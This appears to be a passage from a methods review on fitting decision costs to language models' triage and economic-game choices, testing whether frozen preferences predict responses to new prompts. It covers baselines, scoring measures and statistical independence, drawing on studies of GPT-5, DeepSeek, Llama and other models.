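The commuters' preferences may have been fairly stable. McCarthy (1982) used data from before and after BART opened and found that the earlier coefficients carried over to the later period. Once he updated the earlier model to reflect BART's presence, its predictions were generally accurate compared with those of a model estimated only on the later data. This is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast without any update would be, but it suggests that the new option caused more of the prediction error than any general change in how people weighed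 time and money.

### Freezing the fit

An evaluator can compare the new answers with frozen costs, which come from the original prompts alone, and with refitted costs, which come from answers to the new prompt. Only the comparison with frozen costs tests whether the evaluator could have predicted the new behaviour, but the refitted costs help to explain a failed prediction.

For example, a hospital might start describing patients in tables instead of paragraphs. The evaluator uses the frozen costs to predict the model's answers for 200 new patients, then refits the costs on 100 of those patients and tests the refitted costs on the other 100.

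| Match with frozen costs | Match with refitted costs | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | The costs carried over to the new format |
| 55% | 85% | The model still weighs the errors consistently, but with different costs |
| 55% | 55% | Costs of this form no longer describe the model's answers well |

In the second row, reporting only the refitted score would make the description look successful even though the forecast failed. Yamin and colleagues report predictions of both kinds for prompts that change goals or beliefs.

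A partial refit can narrow down the cause of a drop in the match. If the match returns to 85% when the evaluator refits only the deferral cost, the ratio between the two diagnostic errors has probably carried over. The evaluator should also keep the noise level fixed, but has to ask the model for its beliefs about the new patients, which can be done without looking at its choices.

The evaluator still has decisions to make after freezing the costs. Train had to decide whether to treat walking to BART as similar to walking to a bus, and his coefficients could not determine the answer. Someone who applies diagnostic costs to triage also has to decide whether making an ill patient wait is as bad as missing the illness. An evaluator who decides after seeing the answers can choose whichever option predicts them best. The evaluator should therefore write down the decision in advance, together with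 the prompts, the treatment of refusals, the main measure, and the score that would count as a failure.

#### Keeping related answers together

Repeated answers can make a test too easy. Suppose an evaluator asks a model about 100 patients ten times each and assigns the 1,000 answers at random to the fit and the test. Nearly every patient will appear in both. A program that only memorised each patient's most common answer would score well, even though it could not predict the answer for a new patient.

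In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three language models playing games about shared money and resources. They created 500 scenarios for each game, and asked each model to play 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once. They then divided the scenarios into four groups, keeping every repetition and round of a scenario in the same group. They fitted the preferences on three groups and predicted choices in the fourth, so the predictions were for scenarios that had not been used in the fit.

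They also fitted preferences to 15 sets of questions about dividing money or helping the environment. To test these fits, they left out one set at a time. Two sets can contain the same choice in different words, so a second version of the test also removed from the fitting data any question with the same payoffs as one in the left-out set.

How to split the answers into fitting and test sets depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. If the goal is to predict answers about new patients, all the answers about one patient belong in the same set. For new wording, the answers to each wording stay together instead, even if the same patients appear in both sets.

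#### Showing that the behaviour can change

If the evaluator predicts a change and finds none, the preferences may be irrelevant to the new behaviour, or the test may be unable to detect a change. To help distinguish these explanations, the evaluator can add a positive control, which is a prompt that should change the behaviour for some other reason, such as the direct instructions to make an effort in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a study of writing quality.

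Controls matter just as much when the evaluator predicts no change. Suppose the fitted costs imply that a new prompt will not change how often a model defers, and the model defers on every patient under both the old and new prompts. The prediction is correct, but it would also have been correct for a model that defers whatever the prompt contains. The evaluator could add a prompt that heavily penalises deferral and check whether the model defers less.

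A strong control shows only that the test can detect strong effects. If a blunt instruction changes 40% of the answers and the fitted preferences predict a change in 3% of them, the evaluator also needs enough cases to detect the smaller change.

### What the predictions have to beat

A score of 80% on a new task is hard to interpret unless we also know how well simpler predictions would have done. Beating each of these baselines rules out a different explanation for the score.

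| Baseline | What it predicts | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | The model's most frequent answer to the original prompts | The fit captures some of the differences between cases |
| Past frequencies | Each answer at the same rate as before | The fit assigns better probabilities than the old averages do |
| Stated preferences | The best answer under the costs that the model reports | Fitting the choices was worth more than asking |
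| Instructed goals | The best answer under the costs in the prompt | The model departs from its instructions in ways that the fit captures |
| Flexible predictor | Whatever a statistical program without utilities learned from the original answers | Separating costs from beliefs helps under the new conditions |

The evaluator should calculate the first two baselines from the original data, because the frozen costs do not use the new data either. Fitted costs cannot beat the instructed goals if the model follows its instructions perfectly, so a tie with those goals may mean that the model is following its instructions well. The evaluator also has to allow for errors in the same way when testing the fitted costs and the instructed goals. When Abels and colleagues test the goals they gave their models, they fix only the preferences and still fit the noise, the planning limits and the other sources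 of error.

If the same patients appear under the new prompt, an even tougher baseline is to assume that each patient gets the same answer as before. Only cases where the fitted losses predict a different answer are useful for this comparison. With the invented losses, for example, a prompt that lowers the deferral loss from 0.5 to 0.2 should widen the deferral range from 12.5–50% to 5–80%, so answers should change only for patients between 5% and 12.5% or between 50% and 80%. If 30 of 100 patients are in those ranges, the evaluator should report the score on those 30 separately, because the forecast and the baseline predict the same answers for the other 70.

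#### Economic models against flexible predictors

Andrews and colleagues show why a flexible predictor is a useful baseline when predicting choices between lotteries. They compared two economic models with two machine-learning methods, using data from 44 groups of human subjects in 14 papers. The simpler economic model was expected utility with a single parameter for risk aversion. The other was cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters and allows for people weighing probabilities unevenly. One of the machine-learning methods was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

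When the training and test data came from the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but by small margins. Prospect theory's average error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it, without refitting, to predict another. To allow for groups that are hard for any method to predict, they divided each error by the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted to the second group directly. A ratio of 1 means the method predicted the second group as well as the best method fitted to that group's own data. Prospect theory and the random forest both had a 5th-percentile ratio of 1.02, but the random forest did far worse in the hardest transfers, with a 95th-percentile ratio of 6.42 compared with 2.62 for prospect theory.

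The economic models' advantage seems to come from predicting new lotteries. Thirty of the groups, each from a different country, had answered questions about almost exactly the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on these groups alone, the economic models and the machine-learning methods had nearly identical errors. A simple example shows why new lotteries matter. A decision tree that has seen only one lottery, which people valued at $3, will predict $3 for every other lottery, including one that pays at least $10. Expected utility would predict at least $10 for that lottery.

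By analogy, fitted costs should help most when the new patients have different probabilities of illness from the old ones, because the formula gives a prediction at any probability. They lose this advantage when a prompt changes the model's answers about the same patients, unless the evaluator can tell from the prompt how the costs or beliefs should change.

### Measuring the accuracy of a prediction

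Accuracy is the share of answers predicted correctly, which for fitted losses is the consistency score on the new cases. It ignores how confident each prediction was. If the model defers on the patient at 40%, the predictions from the invented losses and from losses ten times as large both count as correct, although the first gave deferral a probability of 45% and the second 73%.

Log-likelihood takes this confidence into account. It is the logarithm of the probability that the fit gave to the model's actual answer, averaged over the cases, so a perfect score is 0. Guessing equally among three answers scores −1.10. If the model defers on the patient at 40%, the smaller losses score −0.80 and the larger ones −0.31. If the model answers "not ill", the smaller losses score −1.90 and the larger ones −11.3, because the larger losses gave that answer almost no probability. A few such cases can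 dominate the average, so it helps to report accuracy as well.

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with how often the answers occur. Among cases where the fit predicts about a 70% chance of deferral, the model should defer about 70% of the time. But if a model defers on half its patients, predicting a 50% chance of deferral for everyone is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help identify which patients it will defer on.

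For options with a natural order, such as contributing between 0 and 10 tokens to a shared fund, Abels and colleagues also use a score that penalises a prediction less when it is close to the actual choice.

To learn how much a prompt will help, an evaluator can compare the predicted and actual effects of several prompts. Correlation, a common measure for this, shows only whether the points lie near a straight line. In this invented example, the evaluator predicts how far four prompts will reduce the total loss from a model's decisions. The last two columns give two possible results.

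| Prompt | Predicted reduction | Actual reduction, result 1 | Actual reduction, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | −20% |
| B | 20% | 10% | −10% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| D | 60% | 30% | 30% |

The correlation is 1 in both cases. In result 1, every prediction is twice the actual effect, with an average error of 16.25 percentage points. Predicting no effect for every prompt would have given the same average error. In result 2, every prediction is 30 points too high, and prompts A and B make the decisions worse.

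Correlation is enough for choosing the best of the four prompts, which is D either way, but not for deciding whether prompt C will achieve a reduction of 30%. The evaluator should also report the average error and the slope of the line relating actual effects to predicted ones. In result 1 the slope is 0.5, which shows the twofold overestimate. In result 2 the slope is 1, so only the average error shows the problem.

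### Counting the independent tests

Significance tests usually assume that the points are independent. Points from the same language model usually aren't, because a tendency such as deferring too often affects all of them. Points from the same medical domain can share an unusual mix of patients or an inaccurate set of reference probabilities.

The p-values that Yamin and colleagues report for the correlations in the May study would be right for about 96 independent points, but the data come from only 16 combinations of four models and four domains. When the prompt supplied a probability, each combination produced only one set of prompted decisions. They scored that same set under several cost functions, so the scores are not independent.

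A correlation of 0.5 has a p-value below one in a million with 96 independent points, but about 0.05 with 16. There may be fewer than 16 independent points here, since the combinations share models and domains, and two of the four models are GPT-5 at different settings.

One remedy is to resample whole groups of related points when calculating the uncertainty. Abels and colleagues resample scenarios instead of individual rounds, so a scenario with many rounds does not count as many separate tests. This fairly measures the uncertainty about new scenarios for their three models. To measure the uncertainty about a fourth model, the evaluator would have to treat each model as a single unit, which leaves only three units.

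Andrews and colleagues calculate how confidently an evaluator can use errors in earlier domains to bound the error in the next one, if all the domains are drawn in the same way. With 44 groups of subjects, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed errors has at least an 81% chance of containing the error in the next transfer. With only four medical domains, there are 12 ways to fit the costs in one domain and test them in another. The formula from Andrews and colleagues then guarantees only a 60% chance that the error in a fifth domain will be no larger than the worst of those 12 errors. Even this assumes that the domains were chosen at random, which is rarely true when an evaluator picks diseases with convenient data.

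Adding patients to the four domains makes the fitted costs more precise but leaves the 60% unchanged. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in new domains and can add 2,000 patients will usually learn more from 200 in each of ten new domains than from 2,000 in an old one.

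## Predicting the effect of prompts that change goals or beliefs

A user can try to improve a model's decisions by telling it which errors matter most or by giving it better information. Yamin and colleagues tried both with their diagnostic prompts, then checked whether the costs and beliefs measured under the original prompt could predict how much each addition would help. The predictions were moderately good for prompts that stated new costs but failed for prompts that supplied a probability. The failure matters more for revealed preferences, because only the predictions that failed rely on the fitted costs to work out the model's new answers.

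### From a prompt to a predicted benefit

The prompt that changes goals lists the losses for a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral, followed by the usual two questions. The prompt that changes beliefs gives the patient's reference probability of having the condition and does not mention losses.

The prediction takes four steps:

1. Find the best answer for each patient under the fitted costs and the model's reported probabilities.
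2. Replace only what the prompt targets, either the costs or the probabilities, and find the best answers again.
3. Add up the losses from each set of answers, given which patients were actually ill.
4. Express the difference as a percentage of the first total.

If L_before and L_after are the total losses before and after the change of prompt, the predicted percentage fall in loss is 100 × (L_before − L_after) ÷ L_before. Both totals use the user's costs, because the aim is to measure how well the answers serve the user. The realised fall uses the same formula with the model's actual answers.

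In this invented example, the fitted costs are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed diagnosis and 0.5 for a deferral, while the prompt gives costs of 1, 1 and 0.4. Under the fitted costs, "defer" is the best answer when the probability of disease is between 12.5% and 50%. Under the prompt's costs, it is best only between 40% and 60%. The model does not apply the prompt's costs to one of the five patients. The losses in brackets are calculated with the prompt's costs.

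| Reported probability | True condition | Best answer, fitted costs | Best answer, requested costs | Actual answer to the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Healthy | Not ill (0) | Not ill (0) | Not ill (0) |
| 20% | Healthy | Defer (0.4) | Not ill (0) | Not ill (0) |
| 30% | Healthy | Defer (0.4) | Not ill (0) | Defer (0.4) |
| 45% | Ill | Defer (0.4) | Defer (0.4) | Defer (0.4) |
| 80% | Ill | Ill (0) | Ill (0) | Ill (0) |
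| Total loss | | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The predicted fall is from 1.2 to 0.4, or 67%. If the model's original answers matched the fitted costs, the actual fall is from 1.2 to 0.8, or 33%.

The evaluator can then refit the costs to the new answers. Costs of 1, 2 and 0.5 make "defer" the best answer between 25% and 50%, which matches all five answers and reproduces the 33% fall. Under these costs, the model seems to treat a missed diagnosis as less serious than before, but still more serious than a false alarm. With only five patients, many other sets of costs would fit equally well.

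The calculation uses the patients' true conditions, so luck affects the result. If the patient at 20% had been ill, the same answers would have given a predicted rise in loss of 17% and a realised rise of 50%. This luck moves both figures together, so it can make them agree more closely than they would for new patients.

An evaluator forecasting the effect on future patients doesn't know who will be ill, so they have to average over the probabilities. If the reported probabilities are accurate, the expected loss in the example falls by only 21%, from 1.45 to 1.15. The 67% was much larger because all three patients with a risk of 30% or less were healthy.

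### How far the models moved towards the requested costs

Yamin and colleagues refitted the costs after each request and measured how far the two cost ratios had moved towards the requested values. They used a logarithmic scale, on which doubling and halving a ratio are equal steps. In the example above, the ratio of missed-diagnosis cost to false-alarm cost starts at 4, the user asks for 1, and the refit gives 2, so the ratio has moved 50% of the way. The deferral ratio starts at 0.5, the user asks for 0.4, and the refit still gives 0.5, so this ratio has not moved.

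The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but the distance varied widely between models, domains and requested costs.

| Result | Movement from the original ratio to the requested one | Model with the largest share of such results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong way | Away from the requested ratio | DeepSeek R1 |
| Undershoot | Less than 80% of the way | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
| On target | 80% to 120% of the way | GPT-5, high reasoning |
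| Overshoot | More than 120% of the way | Llama 4 Scout |

GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning and 25.0% at minimal reasoning. DeepSeek did so more often than GPT-5 at either level. More reasoning may have helped GPT-5 follow the requested costs, but long reasoning does not guarantee this, since DeepSeek also reasons at length before it answers.

Some of the wrong-way results may be less serious than they look, because a small change can count as a large movement when a ratio starts close to the requested value. Suppose the deferral ratio starts at 0.5 and the user asks for 0.4. A refitted ratio of 0.55 would count as moving 43% of the distance in the wrong direction, and a ratio of 0.3 as moving 229% of the way to the target. Either could result from sampling error. An evaluator should therefore also report how far the new ratio is from the requested one, which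 in both cases is less than a factor of 1.4.

Wrong-way movement was more common for the ratio between the two diagnostic errors than for the deferral ratio. This may be because of where the ratios started, and not because instructions about deferral were easier to follow. Some models deferred on almost every patient under the original prompt, which put their fitted deferral ratios near zero. If the ratio starts at 0.01 and the user asks for 0.4, any increase counts as movement in the right direction. Those models' choices also gave little information about how they weighed the two errors, so the starting estimate of that ratio was imprecise.

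The sample reply may also be a cause, because it shows a deferral in the original prompt but not in the prompt with costs. A model that copied the sample reply would defer less often, regardless of the costs the user requested.

#### An ambiguity in the requested costs

The prompt defines the total loss as the misclassification loss plus the "deferral cost if you chose to defer". But the model must also give a diagnosis on the second line even when it defers on the first. Under one reasonable interpretation, deferring adds to the loss without removing the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, so it is never worthwhile.

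In the five-patient example, a model that read the prompt this way would answer "not ill" for the patient at 45% and miss an illness. The total loss would fall by 17%, to 1.0, instead of by the predicted 67%. The evaluator would conclude that the model assigned too large a loss to deferral, although the model had followed the instructions as it understood them. To avoid this ambiguity, the prompt could state that a deferral adds a loss of 0.4 whatever the model writes on the second line.

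#### Costs that also change beliefs

Refitting also assumes that telling the model how bad each error is did not change its beliefs. Suppose a user tells the model to treat a missed diagnosis as four times as bad as a false alarm and does not allow it to defer. The model should then answer "ill" when it thinks the probability of illness is above 20%. It would normally give a particular patient a 15% chance of being ill, but after reading the instruction it raises its estimate to 22% and answers "ill". An evaluator who still uses the 15% would infer that the model treats a missed diagnosis as more than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and would record that it overshot the requested ratio.

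This might explain some of Llama's overshooting, since adding costs to the belief prompt changed Llama's reported probabilities more than any other model's. Yamin and colleagues checked by repeating the analysis with beliefs from a prompt that included the costs. This changed the fitted deferral ratio by a median of 0.21 for Llama and between 0.05 and 0.07 for the other models. The overall pattern of movement was similar, so changing beliefs are probably not the main reason models missed the requested costs.

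### Predicting the benefit of new costs

Yamin and colleagues compared the predicted and realised falls in loss across models, domains and cost functions. Each prediction in the table starts from the answers that are best under the original fitted costs and reported beliefs. The predictions differ only in the costs and beliefs used to simulate the answers to the new prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Costs for the new answers | Beliefs for the new answers | Correlation with the realised fall |
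|---|---|---|---|
| New costs | As requested | As reported | 0.56 |
| New costs | Refitted to the new answers | As reported | 0.91 |
| True probability | Fitted to the original answers | True probability | −0.26 |
| True probability | Refitted to the new answers | True probability | 0.75 |

The first prediction is a forecast, because the evaluator can make it before seeing any answers to the new prompt. Its correlation of 0.56 means requests with a larger predicted benefit tended to have a larger realised benefit, with the predictions accounting for about 31% of the variation. If we treat the 16 combinations of model and domain as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is very uncertain.

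A correlation also does not show whether the forecasts were the right size. They are calculated as if the model follows the requested costs perfectly, so they will often be too optimistic for a model that only partly adopts them. A few large failures could also strongly influence the correlation, because a loss can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any amount. For example, a rise from 0.4 to 1.2 counts as −200%.

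#### The small role of the fitted costs in the forecast

The forecast needs the original fitted costs only to work out the loss before the new prompt, since the evaluator uses the requested costs for the answers after it. But the evaluator already has the model's actual answers to the original prompt, and can add up their losses without fitting any costs.

If the model in the example had also deferred on the patient at 5%, its original loss would have been 1.6. If it then followed the request perfectly, its loss would fall by 75%, to 0.4. An evaluator who started from the actual answers would predict this fall correctly, but one who started from the fitted costs would still predict 67%.

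Yamin and colleagues simulate the original answers to test whether a description in terms of beliefs and costs captures the effect of the prompt, so it makes sense to use that description both before and after the change. But the 0.56 is weak evidence that fitted costs help an evaluator forecast. A better test would compare this forecast with one that starts from the actual answers. If the second forecast did at least as well, the useful inputs would be the model's reported beliefs and an assumption that it roughly follows instructions.

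#### What the refitted costs add

The second prediction uses costs fitted to the model's answers to the new prompt, so it isn't a forecast of those answers. Its correlation of 0.91 shows that changing the costs while keeping the original beliefs can describe most of the change in loss. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the forecast went wrong mainly because models only partly adopted the requested costs, not because costs and beliefs couldn't explain their new answers.

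The result could have been different if, for example, the new prompt had made a model answer "ill" for the patient with a 5% chance of being ill and "not ill" for the patient with an 80% chance. No costs could have reproduced both answers, because any costs that make "ill" the best answer at 5% also make it the best answer at every higher probability. The refit would then usually have accounted poorly for the loss.

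But matching the total loss is easier than matching the individual answers. After prompts with new costs, the refitted costs matched only about three-quarters of each model's answers. Suppose the model in the example had deferred on the patients at 20% and 45%, instead of those at 30% and 45%. The refitted costs of 1, 2 and 0.5 would have matched only three of the five answers, but the predicted total would have been exactly right, because one unexpected deferral replaced another.

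The match between answers and refitted costs also varied by domain, averaging 85% on heart disease and 67% on fever. A hospital that cares about which patients get a diagnosis, not just the total loss, should give these figures more weight than the 0.91 correlation.

Neither the matches nor the correlation shows that the model did what the user asked. A model's answers can match its refitted costs on every patient even when those costs are far from the requested ones. To measure how well the model followed the request, an evaluator can compare the refitted costs with the requested costs and count how many answers are best under the requested costs.

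### Supplying the true probability

When a prompt supplies a probability, the evaluator replaces the model's beliefs with it and keeps the fitted costs. The forecast fails if those costs apply only under the original prompt.

In a second invented example with the same original answers, the prompt supplies more accurate probabilities. The losses in brackets again use the user's penalties of 1, 1 and 0.4, which the prompt does not mention. The last column shows the answers of a model that still treats a missed diagnosis as four times as bad as a false alarm, but whose penalty for deferring rises from 0.5 to 1 when the prompt gives a probability.

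| Reported probability | Supplied probability | True condition | Original answer | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | Healthy | Not ill (0) | Not ill (0) | Not ill (0) |
| 20% | 10% | Healthy | Defer (0.4) | Not ill (0) | Not ill (0) |
| 30% | 30% | Healthy | Defer (0.4) | Defer (0.4) | Ill (1) |
| 45% | 60% | Ill | Defer (0.4) | Ill (0) | Ill (0) |
| 80% | 90% | Ill | Ill (0) | Ill (0) | Ill (0) |
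| Total loss | | | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The evaluator predicts a fall of 67% but finds a fall of 17%. The prediction is wrong for the patient whose probability of illness stayed at 30%. With a deferral cost of 1, the model never defers, and it calls a patient ill when that probability is above 20%.

Yamin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between these forecasts and the realised falls, so larger predicted benefits tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones. With 16 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.67 to 0.27. The data therefore do not establish a negative relationship, but they show that the forecasts were of little use for deciding where a probability would help most.

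The correlation rose to 0.75 when Yamin and colleagues used costs fitted to the answers given with the true probability in the prompt. Nothing else in the calculation changed, so the original forecasts must have failed mainly because they combined the old costs with the new probabilities. Yamin and colleagues interpret the change in costs as an unintended change in preferences. They write that when a prompt includes an explicit probability, models "act as if deferral becomes more costly relative to diagnostic errors".

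The correlation of 0.75 is lower than the 0.91 for prompts with new costs, although the refitted costs matched the individual answers much better here. Most of the remaining error may come from the simulated original answers, because the original costs matched the model's actual answers less well. The two correlations are also not directly comparable, because they depend on how widely the realised benefits vary.

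### Other explanations for the failed forecasts

The fitted costs reflect anything that makes an answer more or less likely, so a higher fitted deferral cost shows that the model deferred less readily at a given probability, but not why.

One simple explanation is that the true probability gave the models new information. Yamin and colleagues included a condition that helps to test this, in which they gave each model its own estimate from a separate conversation. If the models had already been acting on those estimates, repeating them should have changed nothing. Instead, the fitted cost ratios changed substantially and the models became more decisive, as they did with the true probability. Better information alone therefore cannot explain the change.

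#### The model may not act on the probability it reports

A model's decision can change when the prompt states the model's own risk estimate, even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose a model treats both diagnostic errors as equally bad and deferring as one-fifth as bad, so it should defer when the probability of illness is between 20% and 80%. When asked, it reports a 10% risk for a patient, but it decides as if the risk were 25%, and defers. If the prompt then states that the risk is 10%, the model uses that figure and answers "not ill".

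The model's costs never changed, but an evaluator who believed the 10% throughout would infer that its deferral cost had risen from below 0.1 to above 0.1. A model that acts on more cautious probabilities than it reports would produce the pattern that Yamin and colleagues describe, and refitting the costs would hide the evaluator's mistake.

Random error in the reports is an unlikely explanation, since averaging repeated reports barely changed the original cost ratios. But averaging cannot remove a consistent gap like this one. An evaluator could look for such a gap by stating the costs in both prompts and adding the model's own estimate to only one. If the estimate still reduced deferral, a change in costs would be a less plausible explanation, but still a possible one, because the models do not follow stated costs exactly.

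#### Models that almost always defer

If a model defers on every original patient, the evaluator learns only that its deferral cost is below some limit. Suppose the model in the last example had done so. With costs of 1 and 4 for the two errors, deferral costs of 0.01 and 0.19 would both explain its answers, but they lead to different predictions for the supplied probabilities. With a cost of 0.01, the model should still defer on everyone, so the predicted fall in loss is zero. With 0.19, it should give the right diagnosis for the patients at 2% and 90%, which reduces the loss from 2.0 to 1.2, a fall of 40%.

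The fitting procedure pushes the deferral cost of such a model towards zero, so the fit will tend to predict no benefit. If the model becomes decisive and diagnoses all five patients correctly, the loss falls by 100%. A few cases like this, with small predicted benefits and large actual ones, could weaken the correlation or even make it negative.

This explanation fits Yamin and colleagues' report that some models almost always deferred in several of the original conditions. It could be tested with the existing data by leaving out every combination in which the model deferred on more than, say, 95% of patients. If the forecasts worked for the rest, the main problem would be too little information in the original choices rather than unstable preferences, and the remedy would be to collect more varied choices under the original conditions.

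#### A different question or a different sample reply

The wording of the decision question may also matter. The prompt asks whether the model can decide if the patient is "likely" to have the condition. Without a stated probability, the model has to make a judgement. If the prompt gives a probability of 30%, the model can simply compare that with 50%, without considering the consequences of an error. It would then say that it can decide, and that the patient is not likely to have the condition.

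A model that used this rule would have a fitted ratio of about 1 between the costs of the two errors, and a deferral cost too high for it ever to defer. Its decisions would also match its fitted costs almost perfectly, as GPT-5's did at high reasoning. But the ratio would reflect how the model understands the word "likely", and would poorly predict what it does when someone asks whether to treat the patient.

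The sample reply also changes when the prompt includes a probability, and this change could have a similar effect. Comparing prompts that give the true probability with prompts that give the model's own estimate does not reveal any such effect, because the sample reply changes in the same way in both.

| Possible cause of the change | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts on more cautious probabilities than it reports | State the same costs with and without the model's own estimate | The estimate still reduces deferral |
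| Original choices with too little variety | Leave out the combinations with almost constant deferral | The forecasts work for the others |
| The word "likely" | Ask whether to treat the patient instead | Supplying a probability reduces deferral much less |
| The sample reply | Show the same sample with and without a probability | Supplying a probability reduces deferral much less |

More than one of these causes could be present, so an evaluator should run all four tests. If deferral still fell sharply with all of them ruled out, the claim that explicit probabilities change a model's preferences would be much stronger.

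The forced answers on the second line could narrow the possible causes further. If supplying the model's own estimate reduced deferral but left the forced answers unchanged, the cause would probably be something specific to deferral, such as the sample reply. If the forced answers changed too, the model's beliefs, its weighing of the two errors or its understanding of the question must also have changed.

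Yamin and colleagues' reading is a reasonable summary of what the models did, but it is unproven as an explanation. The most obvious gap is that they didn't rule out the sample reply as the cause, which they could have done with a small change to the prompt. The cause matters for prediction. If the probability itself makes a model more decisive, the effect should appear in any hospital software that displays a risk score, but if the sample reply is responsible, the effect should disappear when the software uses a different sample reply.

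### Using the costs within a narrower range of prompts

The failed forecasts are a reason not to predict answers to prompts that include a probability using costs fitted to prompts that don't. An evaluator whose hospital displays a risk score should include a score in the prompts used to fit the costs.

Costs fitted this way might be more stable, and the data from Yamin and colleagues could provide a first test. They collected answers to two sets of prompts that differ only in the probability stated, which is the model's own estimate in the first set and the true probability in the second. An evaluator could fit the costs to the answers from the first set, freeze them, and predict the answers from the second. The close fit within each set is encouraging, but it does not show that the same costs fit both.

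A similar approach could improve forecasts for prompts with new costs. The evaluator would measure how far a model usually moves towards the requested ratio, then assume that it will move equally far next time. In the first example, the user asked for a ratio of 1 and the model's ratio fell from 4 to 2, which is halfway on the logarithmic scale. If the model also moved halfway from 4 towards a requested ratio of 16, its new ratio would be 8. The evaluator could predict the model's answers from that ratio without seeing any of them.

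This would let an evaluator forecast the partial obedience that Yamin and colleagues observed. It would work only if the same model moved a similar distance for different requests, but their results suggest that this distance varies considerably. The evaluator could estimate the distance separately for each model and domain, and test the forecasts on requested costs left out of the estimates.

Prompts are only one way to steer a model. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) uses "steering" for any targeted intervention, including changes to a model's weights, decoding strategy or internal activity. *SteeringControl* (2025) tests five methods that act on a model's internal representations, and measures both the intended change and "entanglement", a change in performance on other behaviours. The methods could push a model towards harmful answers,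 or reduce hallucination or bias. The balance between the intended change and the side effects differed between models, so an evaluator can't assume that a method with few side effects in one model will have few in another.

Small changes of context can alter a model's choices even without deliberate steering. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asked models to choose a general principle, then to apply it in specific scenarios. Subtle changes to a scenario could make a model's choice contradict the principle it had chosen. The paper compares stated and revealed preferences, so it does not measure how stable fitted costs are. But its results support checking how contextual details, such as a risk score or a sample reply, affect choices before relying on costs fitted without them.

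## Testing whether preferences carry over to a different decision task

An evaluator who has fitted preferences to a model's diagnoses may want to predict its choices in a task with different rules and options. The two tasks must share some outcomes, or the fitted preferences can't be used to predict choices in the new one. Abels and colleagues tested this kind of prediction with three games that all affect the players' money and the environment. Preferences fitted in one game usually helped to predict choices in another, but those fitted to standard questions about sharing and the environment predicted choices in the games poorly.

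### Three games with the same outcomes

In each game, a language model plays between one and five rounds with a scripted partner. Both players receive 10 tokens per round and choose a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the partner's rule, such as copying the model's previous choice, so the model doesn't have to guess what the partner will do.

In the public goods game, the number is a contribution to a shared project. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor and also pays the partner. If the contributor gets back 0.6 and the partner receives 0.8, contributing one token lowers the model's payoff by 0.4 and raises the partner's by 0.8. In a single round, a selfish model would contribute nothing, and one that valued both payoffs equally would contribute all 10 tokens.

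In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept if their total contribution falls short of a threshold. Suppose each player starts with 10 tokens, the threshold is 10, the partner contributes 5, and a shortfall carries a 90% chance of losing everything. Even a selfish model should then contribute 5, because it keeps 5 tokens for certain, whereas contributing nothing would leave it with 1 on average. If a shortfall carried only a 30% chance of losing half, a selfish model should contribute nothing and keep 8.5 on average.

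In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock. The return on effort falls as total effort rises, and overharvesting can make the stock collapse. In one setting that Abels and colleagues used, the partner's effort is fixed at 4, and a model earns 13.2 tokens in a round by choosing 4 but only 6 by choosing 10. A selfish model would therefore limit its effort.

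The players' choices also change an environmental score, which the prompt reports but nobody can spend. In the resource game, the score follows the stock. In the public goods game, contributions improve the score in some scenarios and worsen it in others, so helping the partner can mean harming the environment.

### One set of preferences, five kinds of error

Abels and colleagues describe a model's preferences in all three games with the same formula:

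value = [m × ((1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff) − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome] ÷ 10

The weights m, q and e measure how strongly money, inequality and the environment influence the model's choices. Their absolute values add up to 1, and q is negative if the choices favour inequality. The altruism parameter a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. In the public goods example above, a model with all its weight on money should contribute if a is more than one-third.

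Five more parameters allow for departures from the best choice. Precision is the inverse of the softmax noise level. Lapses and repetition are the errors described earlier, although repetition can also be a tendency to avoid the previous choice. Discounting gives later rounds less weight, and one-step planning leaves them out of some decisions entirely.

Whether a model plans ahead affects what we can infer from its contributions. Suppose the partner in the public goods game copies the model's last contribution. A selfish model that plans ahead contributes in the early rounds, because it loses 0.4 on each token now and gains 0.8 when the partner copies it. It contributes nothing in the last round. A selfish model that ignores later rounds never contributes, and a sufficiently altruistic model contributes in every round. Abels and colleagues estimate preferences and errors together to compare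 such explanations, though they acknowledge that the fit cannot uniquely separate preferences from errors.

### The questions and the personas

To compare the games with more conventional measurements, they also gave the models 15 sets of questions, ten from earlier research and five of their own, with 220 choices in total. Some asked the model to divide tokens between itself and a passive recipient. Others asked it to choose between tokens for itself and either money for an environmental charity or the retirement of EU emission permits. They fitted the same preference formula to the answers. Since these choices have no later rounds, the only errors in this fit were imprecision and lapses.

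The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all with open weights. Each played under 24 personas, which are written instructions about what to value. One tells the model to care only about the environment, and another tells it to try to balance its own payoff against the environment. Twenty-three personas correspond to numerical targets for the preference weights, although the models were given only the words. The remaining persona tells the model to be indifferent to everything, so it has no target. In a control condition, the models received no persona.

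### Concern for others that nearly vanished in the games

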